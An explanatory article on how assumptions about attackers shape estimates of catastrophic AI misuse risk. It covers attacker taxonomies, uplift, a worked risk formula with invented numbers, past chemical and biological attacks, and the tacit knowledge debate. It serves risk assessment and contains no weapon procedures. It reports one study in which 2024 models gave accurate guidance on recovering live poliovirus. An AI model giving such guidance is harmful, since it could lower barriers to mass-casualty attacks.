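# How the Assumed Attacker Changes Conclusions About Catastrophic AI Misuse

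## How an assumed attacker enters a risk assessment

AI developers, governments and research institutes try to estimate whether an AI model could help someone cause a catastrophe, most often with a biological or chemical weapon or through an attack on computer systems. They test what the model can do and make assumptions about the attacker, the person or organization that would misuse it (many sources say "threat actor"). These assumptions matter because an attacker needs more than a model. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, treats misuse risk as depending on the model, on attackers' motivations, resources and constraints, and on society's defenses.

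Suppose a new model answers questions about failed laboratory work on dangerous viruses as well as a specialist does. Two assessors must judge whether someone could use it to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. They agree on the model's test scores but assume different attackers. One pictures a man with a general science degree working alone at home. She rates the risk low because good advice will not give him practical laboratory skills or a proper place to work. Her colleague pictures a sect with two microbiologists, a rented building and several years to spare. He rates the risk high because the sect already has the skills and the building, and the model can explain why its last six attempts failed.

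The figure of 50 in this example is a catastrophic threshold, the number of casualties or dollars in damage above which a law or framework treats harm as catastrophic. California's law on advanced AI models, for instance, sets the threshold at 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

Real assessments often leave the attacker vague. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers. It found that some policies describe an attacker in detail, some offer only a label such as "well-resourced", and some don't describe an attacker at all. Two laboratories can then appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers, and nobody can compare their results.

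### Four types of attacker

Most attackers in this literature fit one of four types. A novice has at most a basic technical education and no practical experience in the relevant field. A skilled individual has expertise in the field but no organization supporting them. An organized group is a non-state body with money, time and divided roles, such as a terrorist organization or a crime syndicate. A state program is a government-run or government-backed effort with institutions, facilities and staff.

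The boundaries are rough and vary between reports. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organization GovAI, Righetti (2025) gives non-expert and highly skilled individuals the same budget, $10,000 to $1 million, and separates them by education and access to a laboratory. A higher category, the "moderately capable group", has more than tens of relevant PhDs, purpose-built facilities and $10 million to $1 billion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report that applies a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, uses the same label for a larger group, with hundreds of researchers and facilities like those of a biotech company.

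### What "sophistication" consists of

Descriptions such as "highly sophisticated" cause even more trouble, because sophistication covers several separate things. A gifted programmer may never have worked in a laboratory, and a rich organization may employ nobody who can do the work. Zhang therefore splits the attacker into six attributes and divides each into four or five tiers. The table shows a low, a middle and the top tier of each attribute.

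| Attribute | Low tier | A middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Types prompts into existing interfaces | Builds workflows and tools around models | Does what specialists had thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | No relevant knowledge | Some specific expertise; can plan an approach | Intuitive mastery; innovates |
| Organizational capacity | One person, or a few who share all the work | 12 to 30 people with defined roles | 100 people or more, with institutional memory |
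| Operational infrastructure | What anyone can buy or download | Restricted resources, such as a university laboratory | Large facilities that run for long periods |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | A week to a month | Over six months |

Five attributes with five tiers each and a sixth with four make 12,500 possible attackers, so describing an attacker only as "sophisticated" leaves much unspecified.

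Zhang based the money tiers on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the nerve-agent program of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. For physical attacks, Zhang used records of how long terrorists planned, but for cyberattacks, Zhang used the number of days an intruder stays inside a network before anyone notices. Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an operation.

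An attacker can be well equipped in some ways and poorly equipped in others. In one of Zhang's examples, a radicalized graduate researcher has advanced training in microbiology, has pursued the same goal for several months, and can use a shared university laboratory, but has no helpers, less than $1,000, and little experience with AI beyond consumer chatbots. Testing whether a model can teach biology to beginners is almost no use for assessing how much it would help this attacker, who already knows the biology. Help with planning and logistics might matter a good deal. Zhang therefore recommends testing the model on long planning tasks, with participants who have expertise in the field.

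Zhang also describes a criminal group of five with up to $1 million, rented infrastructure, good technical skills and only days to spend on a target. The group knows little about the particular target, so the relevant test is whether a model can fill that gap quickly. "Moderately capable" would describe the researcher and the criminals equally well, so an evaluator who worked from that phrase would design the wrong test for at least one of them.

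The scheme still leaves room for argument. Zhang places the researcher's technical sophistication in the second tier, for people who run and control their own copy of a model, although the researcher knows only consumer chatbots and so belongs in the first. Zhang also describes the criminals as having "intermediate" fluency with AI but codes their skill as "advanced". Both ratings are one step too high, and other users will probably do no better than the scale's inventor. But readers can at least see the coding and object to it.

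A test's settings also fix some of the assumed attacker's attributes, whether or not anyone chose the settings with an attacker in mind. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which success on cyberattack tasks was higher with larger computing budgets. A test with a small budget therefore understates what an attacker with a larger one could get from the same model.

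### RAND's single scale

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, instead combined the same kinds of factors into one scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They wanted to know who could steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and how much security it would take to stop them. Their five operational capacity levels range from amateur attempts (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues reprint the definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026).

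| Level | Staff | Duration | Budget for the operation | Existing resources | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Many hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | Many professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations, insiders |
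| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | A handful of top-priority state operations |

The levels describe operations, so one organization can appear at several of them. When a capable hacker group attacks many targets at random, it is running an OC2 operation. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for very few. "A state attacker" can therefore mean anything from an operation with 100 people and $10 million to one with 1,000 people and $1 billion.

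The scale matches the four types only loosely. State programs sit at OC4 and OC5, organized groups mostly at OC3, and a skilled individual close to OC2. A novice ranks below the scale, since even OC1 assumes some professional expertise. At OC3, RAND groups a disgruntled senior employee acting alone with a ten-person crime syndicate, because a company must invest about as much to defend against either. This grouping suits a security chief planning a budget better than someone estimating how many such attackers exist or what they would do with a model.

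RAND acknowledges that the scale is a simplification. Each level by definition includes all the capacities of the levels below it, so the scale cannot represent an attacker who is strong in one respect and weak in another. Zhang's graduate researcher would be OC1 by budget and OC3 by duration, and has inside access of a kind that RAND also classes as OC3. RAND did not design the scale for laboratories, but assessors do apply it to more than weight theft. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses it to label attackers in scenarios such as ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure.

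### Baseline and uplift

Attackers can do some harm without the model under assessment, so knowing the attacker is not enough to judge the model. The baseline is what the attacker could do without the model, and uplift is how much the model adds to that. NIST calls the same idea "marginal risk", the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces.

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) pictures each attacker on a ladder whose rungs are resources such as expertise, money, materials and staff. A gate at some height marks the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for that attacker. Attackers start with different rungs in place, and AI can add some of the missing ones but not others. For example, a model may explain how uranium enrichment works, but it cannot supply the uranium.

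The same skill in a model can help one attacker a lot and another only a little. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* hypothesizes that help with forming hypotheses and predicting outcomes gives considerable uplift to skilled individuals and to groups, but it does not list novices. It hypothesizes that help with practical construction gives significant uplift to novices, skilled individuals and smaller groups, but it does not list moderately capable groups, which have hundreds of researchers. These are hypotheses, not measurements, but they fit the idea that attackers gain little from help with work they can already do or work that is too advanced for them to attempt.

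Assessors also disagree about what "without the model" means. Murray and colleagues take negligible or no use of AI as their baseline, as does their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). A developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", and publicly available tools now include other AI models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten participants used Beam, the new model, and ten used an existing model, Kimi K3, so the comparison group also had AI.

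Beam's developer wanted to know what releasing it would add when Kimi K3 was already available. The design is reasonable for that purpose, but it cannot measure how much either model helps a novice compared with having no AI. Nearly everyone in both groups scored zero on a planning task about a single dangerous virus, and the developer concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. That conclusion has to rest on the low scores, because the comparison between the groups could not have shown it. Using the previous model as the baseline can also hide accumulated uplift, since ten successive models could each add a trivial amount and together help a novice substantially.

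### From attackers to a yearly risk

RAND's feasibility scores apply to a single operation, and RAND adds that the chance of at least one success rises when many attackers try. If 200 attackers each make one attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 18%. Any estimate of yearly risk therefore needs the number of attempts as well as the attacker's ability.

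The assessment also needs the exceedance probability, which is the chance that a successful attack causes harm above the catastrophic threshold. An attack counts as successful if the attacker carried it out and did some harm, and most successful attacks harm few people.

For each type of attacker, the yearly rate of threshold-crossing events is then

attempts per year × chance of success × exceedance probability,

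and the total rate is the sum over all types. If events occur independently and at a steady average rate, the chance of no event in a year is exp(−rate), so the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−rate).

Assuming independence simplifies the calculation, but real attackers watch defenses and copy one another, and a foiled plot can deter the next one. Still, the formula shows where each assumption about the attacker enters the calculation.

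All the numbers in the following table are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Attacker | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Exceedance probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 200 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Skilled individual | 20 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Organized group | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.060 |
| State program | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.063 |
| Total | | | | 0.145 |

A rate of 0.145 catastrophes a year means a 13.5% chance of at least one in any given year. Novices make about 90% of the attempts but account for little more than 1% of the rate, while the state program accounts for 43% with one attempt every ten years.

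If a model raises every novice to the skilled individual's level, with a 0.02 chance of success and an exceedance probability of 0.05, the novices' rate rises a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.2. The total becomes 0.343 and the yearly chance 29%. If the model instead helps only the state program, raising its chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9, the total rises by 0.018 to 0.163 and the yearly chance is about 15%. Even a state program that never failed would add only 0.027 to the original total, because its chance of success was already close to the maximum.

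The hundredfold increase for novices is the product of two factors. A higher chance of success alone would multiply their rate by 20, to 0.04. The remaining factor of five comes from assuming that newly competent novices also do as much damage as experienced people when they succeed. A trial in which novices try to complete a task with a model's help can, at best, inform the success column. It provides no evidence about the exceedance column, so a reader who takes it as evidence of a hundredfold increase is assuming the factor of five.

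A model can also change the number of attempts. NIST lists enabling more people to take part in malicious activity as one way a model can do harm. Murray and colleagues separate "efficacy uplift" (attacks succeed more often), "volume uplift" (attackers launch more of them) and "target uplift" (attackers can go after larger, more valuable and better-defended victims). These correspond roughly to the columns for success, attempts and exceedance, although Murray and colleagues calculate expected yearly damage in dollars rather than counting events above a threshold. In the invented state program example, if a model led governments to start twice as many programs, the total would rise by 0.063, more than three times as much as the improvement in success added.

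Novices' tiny chance of success may also change. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modeled this in *Who Should We Fear More*, a 2020 paper in *Health Security*. An attacker in their model must complete a chain of steps. Weak attackers far outnumber powerful ones, but powerful ones are more likely to pass each step. If an attack succeeds, a powerful attacker is the likely culprit. As the number of steps falls, however, weaker attackers can quickly become the more likely culprits.

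Another example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a novice completes each step half the time and a state program 99% of the time. Over ten steps, the novice succeeds about once in a thousand tries and the state program nine times in ten. Even with a hundred novices for every state program, a successful attack is about nine times more likely to come from the state. With only two steps, it is about 25 times more likely to come from one of the novices. A model that only shortens the chain, without making anyone more skilled, could therefore change which attacker an assessor should worry about. Sandberg and Nelson add that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits success the most, so help with easy steps may change very little.

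### The height of the threshold

Exceedance probability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate because large attacks are rare. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper, extrapolates from earlier estimates that casualties from chemical and biological terrorism follow a power law, with each tenfold increase in deaths making an attack about a third as likely. On that curve, about 14% of deadly attacks would kill more than 50 people, and 1% would kill more than 10,000.

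A curve like this pools all attackers, as does the average in the invented example, where 0.145 of the 0.87 successful attacks a year, or 17%, cross the threshold. No attacker in the table has an exceedance probability near 17%, since the probabilities range from 1% for novices to 90% for states. A pooled estimate would stop being valid as soon as the mix of attackers changed, and a helpful model might change that mix.

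Raising the threshold changes each attacker's share of the total, because it doesn't lower all the probabilities in proportion. Suppose the probability of exceeding a much higher level of harm is zero for novices and skilled individuals, 0.02 for groups and 0.5 for state programs. Groups then contribute 2 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.004 and state programs contribute 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.035, so state programs account for about 90% of the total of 0.039.

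| Case | Rate, lower threshold | Yearly chance | Rate, higher threshold | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.145 | 13.5% | 0.039 | 3.8% |
| Novices lifted to skilled individuals' level | 0.343 | 29.0% | 0.039 | 3.8% |
| State program's success lifted to 0.9 | 0.163 | 15.0% | 0.049 | 4.8% |

With the higher threshold, the model's help to novices no longer changes the estimated risk. They succeed twenty times as often as before, but none of their attacks is large enough to count. The threshold therefore determines which attackers matter. A developer and a regulator who agree about everything else, including the model's effect on every attacker, can still reach opposite conclusions about novices if one counts events with 50 casualties and the other counts only far larger ones.

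The zeros for novices and skilled individuals depend on the weapon. They are plausible where harm grows with the size of the attacker's operation, as when someone must produce and deliver a large quantity of a chemical. They are less plausible for a contagious disease, which spreads by itself. Righetti's calculation, similar in form to the one above, covers individuals and groups of up to five people who might cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It divides the world's possible attackers into about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 200 million others. It puts the chance that an attack "takes off" at about 20%, whoever carries it out. In this model, training affects whether someone gets as far as an attack, but not how far the disease then spreads.

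With that structure, help for less trained people matters even at a high threshold. Righetti considers a future model that raises the share of people who could do the laboratory work from 20% to 40% among PhDs and from 1% to 11% among bachelor's graduates, and that also helps plan the operation. Without new safeguards, the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%. The ranges are very wide and overlap, at 0.02% to 1.4% before and 0.15% to 13% after. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. These numbers are judgments and do not deserve much weight. The contrast with the invented example is more reliable because it comes from the structure of the two risk models. Whether a high threshold excludes novices depends on whether the harm scales with the attacker.

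Whether an attacker could reach the threshold is also a different question from whether the model makes them likelier to reach it. In the invented table, the state program can reach even the higher threshold without AI, so it would be just as dangerous if the model gave it no help. Almost no novices reach the lower threshold, yet a model could make the most difference to them. An attacker can also get large uplift without reaching the threshold, like the lifted novices at the higher threshold or, in the CSIS picture, someone who gains several rungs and still stands below the gate.

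Published criteria sometimes combine two questions: whether a model adds anything to public tools, and whether that addition is enough for the assumed attacker to succeed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer's framework that sets its limit at "material uplift" that would enable a person without subject expertise to produce and deploy a weapon reliably. A model must meet both conditions to cross that limit. The evaluation also criticizes the framework for not specifying how much uplift is material.

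The distinction helps clarify a current dispute in biosecurity. Righetti focuses on lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference, and describes the result as closer to a lower bound on total biological risk. Al Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that the field's attention to lone attackers leaves "state-based and terrorist group threats dangerously under-examined". Righetti's reason concerns uplift, while Hersman and Nelson are asking where an attack might come from. At the lower threshold in the invented table, groups and states account for 85% of the baseline rate, while novices have by far the most room to improve.

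## What past chemical and biological attackers achieved

Most of the evidence about what attackers can do without capable AI models comes from chemical and biological attacks before the 2020s, when no attacker had such a model. Few of these attacks hurt many people. The five events below, from 1984 to 2001, involved two religious groups, a government and probably one expert working alone, but no novices.

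In September and October 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh poisoned restaurant customers in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella. The poisoning was part of a plan to keep voters away from a county election in which their nearby commune wanted to win seats. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997) counted 751 cases. Forty-five people went to hospital and nobody died.

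On March 16, 1988, near the end of Iraq's war with Iran, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons. Estimates usually put the dead at 3,200 to 5,000 and the injured at 7,000 to 10,000.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, carried out two deadly attacks with the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 it killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto, in a neighborhood where three judges hearing a lawsuit against the sect lived. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway. The reported death toll from the Tokyo attack has risen from 12 in *What lessons can we learn from the Japanese sarin attacks?* (2005) to 13 in *Voices of victims, their families and the bereaved* (2020), published by Japan's security intelligence agency (PSIA), and 14 in *Ex-ER Doctor Recalls Fear Treating Victims in 1995 Sarin Attack* (2025).

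The anthrax letters of autumn 2001, addressed to US senators and news organizations, killed five people and sickened 17. In 2010 the Justice Department formally concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, so he was never tried, and in 2011 the department itself disputed his involvement, according to Time (2013). If the department's 2010 conclusion was right, the attacker was a skilled individual with access to a government laboratory. Such an insider does not fit well into any of the usual four attacker types.

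The table tests each event against three thresholds that laws and company frameworks use in various wordings.

| Event | Attacker | Over 50 killed or seriously injured? | Over 100? | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 1984 | Organized group | No | No | Almost certainly not |
| Halabja, 1988 | State program | Yes | Yes | Unknown, but it passes on deaths |
| Matsumoto, 1994 | Organized group | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | Probably not |
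| Tokyo, 1995 | Organized group | Probably | Only on a broad definition | Probably not |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Skilled individual (disputed) | No | No | Depends on which costs count |

Only the Halabja attack passes both casualty tests by every count. Iraq used an air force and an industrial weapons program to kill several hundred times as many people there as Aum killed in Tokyo. This fits the earlier point that harm from chemical weapons grows with the size of the operation.

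The Oregon poisonings fail the 50 test even if every hospital admission counts as a serious injury. But the commune was trying to make voters sick rather than kill them, so the absence of deaths is only weak evidence that it couldn't have killed people.

### Counting the injured in Tokyo

More than 5,000 people sought medical help after the subway attack, most of them with mild symptoms or none. Whether the attack crossed a casualty threshold depends on which of the others are classed as "seriously injured" and when they were counted.

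| Who counts as seriously injured | Dead plus seriously injured | Over 50? | Over 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The severely poisoned | 12 + 54 = 66 | Yes | No |
| Those in critical condition the next day | 8 + 75 = 83 | Yes | No |
| Those in serious condition a week later | 10 + a handful | No | No |
| The moderately and severely poisoned | 12 + 54 + 984 = 1,050 | Yes | Yes |

The grades of poisoning come from *What lessons can we learn from the Japanese sarin attacks?*, which does not specify whether the 54 severe cases include people who died. If they include all 12 deaths, the total falls from 66 to 54, just above the threshold. The next-day count comes from The Moscow Times' *Suspect Also Injured In Nerve Gas Assault*. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reports that nearly 1,000 people needed hospital care, some for only a few hours, so counting every hospital stay as serious would give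 a total near the table's largest.

The count from a week later is so low partly because the patients got good care. In the Los Angeles Times' *Luck Played Role in Aid for Victims*, doctors credited quick treatment and luck. The attack came just after the hour when hospitals usually hold staff meetings, so plenty of staff were on hand. A doctor in Matsumoto who had treated nerve gas patients the year before saw the news on television and alerted his colleagues in Tokyo. Without his warning, the same attack might have left more than 100 people dead or seriously injured. The exceedance probability therefore depends partly on hospital care, and an assessor who estimates it from the attacker's skill alone will get it wrong.

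The Matsumoto attack is also hard to classify. *What lessons can we learn* reports that 58 people were admitted to hospital and all recovered, while Olson says about 200 needed at least one night in hospital. Adding the seven dead brings the total to 65 or about 207 people. A strict definition that excludes anyone who recovered fully would leave only the seven who died.

Each of the two attacks probably caused less than $1 billion in damage. In Tokyo, the three contaminated subway lines were running normally the next day.

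### The cost of the anthrax letters

The letters killed or sickened 22 people in all, so they fail both casualty tests even if every illness counts. Whether they meet the cost threshold depends on the estimate. The FBI's clean-up estimate of $1 billion, reported in Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011), is right at the threshold. Researchers at Concordia University in Montreal later estimated that making government and private buildings safe cost $320 million, which Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* (2012) reports as the more accurate figure. That is well below the threshold even after adjusting for inflation, since US prices have not quite doubled since 2001.

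Clean-up was only part of the cost. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported three forecasts by the US Postal Service, totaling almost $3.3 billion: $60 million to treat workers and to test and clean its buildings, $1.2 billion for protective measures in the 2002 fiscal year, and $2 billion in lost revenue as people sent less mail. These were early forecasts by an organization in serious financial trouble, and at least one was far too low. Cleaning a single mail center in Washington ended up costing $130 million, more than twice the $60 million forecast for treatment, testing and clean-up everywhere.

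Whether the letters count as a billion-dollar catastrophe therefore depends on what counts as damage. They easily qualify if damage includes spending on protective equipment against future attacks and revenue lost because of the public's reaction, but probably don't if it includes only the clean-up. Under the broader definition, one person who killed five people caused a catastrophe in the legal sense, so an assessor who had excluded lone attackers because they kill few people would have to include them.

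### Why Aum did worse than its resources suggested

Judged by its resources alone, Aum was about as capable as a non-state attacker gets. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, some two dozen properties there, and offices in three other countries. One of its leaders estimated its net worth at about $1.5 billion. On Zhang's scale, the sect would rank in the top tier for money, organization and time.

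The sect's biological program nonetheless hurt nobody, as far as anyone knows. Between 1990 and 1995 the sect made several attempts to release biological agents in and around Tokyo, and by one estimate it produced 450 metric tons of liquid for the first of them. Members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed healthy. The chemical program did kill people, about 20 in the two sarin attacks, but it fell well short of what the sect had planned. The sect had designed its main plant to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year. When it attacked Tokyo, the plant was idle after an accident.

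The fullest explanation is in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the team, which interviewed former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row.

Aum struggled partly because its scientists had the wrong training. The head of the biological program was a virologist trying to work with bacteria. Aum had the money and buildings of what Righetti calls a "moderately capable group", but not the tens of relevant PhDs. The sect recruited graduates easily, but Olson describes most of them as young and inexperienced, and its attempt to hire Russian chemical weapons engineers failed.

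The sect also managed itself badly. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study, says that senior figures exaggerated their progress to please the leader, Shoko Asahara. The same people did much of the practical work, including driving the trucks, because so few could know the secret. Members were also distracted by other projects, such as looking into earthquake machines and buying land in Australia to prospect for uranium. In March 1995, one member assigned to prepare a biological attack on a subway station deliberately left out the agent.

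Danzig's team called the police pursuit of the sect "remarkably lax", yet each encounter with the police set the weapons program back. In 1990 the police, who did not yet know about the weapons, arrested three of the sect's leaders for land fraud. Expecting a raid, the sect dismantled its weapons facilities, and it did not revive the biological program until 1992.

Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, calls the biological failure overdetermined. The sect probably never obtained a dangerous strain. Even if it had, it would probably have struggled to produce the agent, and then to spread it without harming its own members. After solving one of these problems, it would still have faced the next, as in Sandberg and Nelson's chain of steps.

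*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that experts in a neighboring field may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and that organized groups can turn information into capability by pooling skills and facilities. Aum Shinrikyo's virologist fits both descriptions, since he lacked expertise in bacteria and had a large organization behind him. A test on novices would therefore be a poor guide to how much an AI model would have helped him. However, a model would not have stopped the group's lieutenants from lying to their leader, Shoko Asahara.

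Aum was also an adaptive attacker, one that changes its means in response to obstacles. It pursued both biological and chemical weapons and came to rely on the chemical ones when its biological attacks failed. Asahara decided that the Americans had exaggerated the biological threat to lure groups like his into wasting time. Aum would look like a complete failure in an assessment that covered only biological weapons, although it killed about 20 people by other means.

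### The tacit knowledge argument

Danzig thought the sect's two programs fared differently because they required different skills. A trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Such know-how, gained by doing, is called tacit knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous in the 1960s by arguing that science depends on learned practice and tradition as well as explicit methods.

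In biosecurity, the fullest case for tacit knowledge as a barrier is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which compared state programs, including those of the Soviet Union and Iraq, with Aum's. Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Making a biological weapon takes practical skills that written instructions do not fully convey.
2. People acquire these skills through practice, usually beside someone who already has them.
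3. Secrecy makes such learning difficult, because a hidden group cannot easily hire specialists, consult outsiders or keep one team on a problem for years.
4. Past programs had money and access to the scientific literature, and many still failed or took much longer than planned.
5. A language model supplies only words.

Therefore a model gives little uplift to an attacker without hands-on experience.

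The historical evidence that attackers fail for lack of tacit knowledge is weaker than it looks. Aum lacked that knowledge, but it also lacked honest managers, a steady plan and probably a dangerous strain, so nobody can say how much of its failure was due to missing laboratory skill. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) already puzzled over why a group with such impressive resources and dedicated people had failed. Ouagrham-Gormley's own account gives organization and management a large role alongside individual skill. The anthrax letters fit the argument better, at least if the FBI was right, because the man it blamed had spent years working with the bacterium. The Oregon commune fits it badly, because it had its own laboratory but nothing like a weapons program, and it still made 751 people ill. The barrier must therefore be lower for some agents than for others.

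*Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime* (James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, 2014) treats tacit knowledge as a serious obstacle to making biological weapons, but also considers how new technologies and new ways of sharing skills might weaken that obstacle. An assessor who accepts this view can't assume that evidence from the Soviet program or Aum will apply to future attackers.

### Brent and McKelvey's challenge

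Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND in December, go further and reject the argument's premise. They think developers' safety assessments rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier and so create a false sense of security. In an earlier version from June, they say more bluntly that assessments "mistakenly assume" that biological weapons require such knowledge, and that the time for meaningful improvements to the tests may already have passed.

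Brent and McKelvey's main historical evidence is Anders Behring Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who bombed central Oslo in July 2011. He had no scientific training and no teacher, yet he made his own explosives with information from the internet. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, Brent and McKelvey judge his work considerably more complex than the laboratory manipulations researchers use with animal viruses. They then break "tacit knowledge" into separate capabilities and argue that a model can give verbal guidance on each. In their own dialogues, three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus in a laboratory.

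Breivik's case refutes a strong version of the tacit knowledge argument, the claim that nobody can acquire the skills without a teacher. It is consistent with the weaker claim that the skills take practice. According to the blog post, his notes record repeated troubleshooting and choices that his instructions had not settled. He seems to have gained tacit knowledge by himself over many months. By the end he was no longer a novice in any useful sense, and an assessment that assigns each attacker a fixed skill level cannot represent that change. If the weaker claim is right, a model might help most by shortening the period of trial and error, and a test that gives participants only a few hours could miss that.

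His case is also limited as evidence about biology, because he worked with chemicals, which Danzig had classed as easier. A process with many complicated steps can still depend less on feel than a simpler one with living organisms, so Brent and McKelvey's comparison of complexity does not settle whether his case applies to biology. As Bleek points out, Breivik's manifesto also recommended biological weapons, especially anthrax, but no evidence has emerged that he obtained the bacterium or could have produced it, and he may never have seriously tried.

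The Breivik example also has a selection problem, because Brent and McKelvey chose him for having succeeded. People who attempt something similar and give up rarely leave a long written record, so his case proves that a determined amateur can succeed but doesn't show how many could. In the formula from the previous section, he counts as one success in an unknown number of attempts.

A person may be unable to carry out accurate guidance from a model. Chan and colleagues discuss Brent and McKelvey's objection alongside controlled laboratory studies, including one with novices. They conclude that tacit knowledge and physical work remain substantial barriers, and that AI helps more with purely digital tasks. The laboratory studies are better evidence of what beginners can do at the bench. But they cover models from mid-2025 or earlier, Brent and McKelvey's evidence covers models from 2024, and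 developers have since released far stronger ones. Neither side has measured what a motivated person could do working with a model for a year, which is the case that Breivik's example makes relevant.

### Lone attackers and conventional weapons

Breivik killed 77 people, more than Aum killed in all its attacks. His bomb, the technically demanding part of the attack and the part that interests Brent and McKelvey, killed eight of them. He shot the other 69 on the island of Utøya later the same day. In Las Vegas in 2017, another man acting alone shot and killed 58 people at a concert, and two more later died of their wounds.

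Both men crossed the 50 threshold on deaths alone, without an organization or advanced scientific training. An assessor therefore cannot rule out unsophisticated attackers on the grounds that they could not kill 50 people. The assessor has to argue that they could not do so with a chemical or biological weapon, which depends on the difficulty of the weapon and on arguments like the one about tacit knowledge.

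The two shootings also matter for judging uplift. If a man could already kill more than 50 people with guns, a model that helped him kill as many by other means would not give him a new capacity for catastrophe, though it might if it let him do far more harm. Most people who simply want to kill will probably choose a method they already understand, which keeps biological attempts rare. A model that made an unfamiliar weapon seem manageable could make those attempts more common, even if it didn't improve anyone's chance of success.

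### How much five events can support

After Aum's attacks, several senior American figures predicted that terrorists would cause a mass-casualty event with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). No attack on that scale followed, but the years without one allow only a rough estimate of how often such attacks happen.

If no individual or non-state group killed more than 50 members of the public in a chemical or biological attack from 1984 to 2025, the record is compatible with any rate well below 7% a year. Even at 7%, the chance of 42 years without such an attack would have been exp(−0.07 × 42), or about 5%. If the threshold of 50 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, and only the 1995 Tokyo subway sarin attack exceeded it, the standard 95% interval for one event in 42 years runs from about 0.06% to 13% a year,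 a more than 200-fold range.

Small changes in a rare risk are even harder to detect. If the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic were 0.15%, the lower of Righetti's two rates, the chance of 42 years without one would be 94%. At the higher rate, about 1.0%, it would be 66%. A long quiet period would therefore barely help distinguish the two rates.

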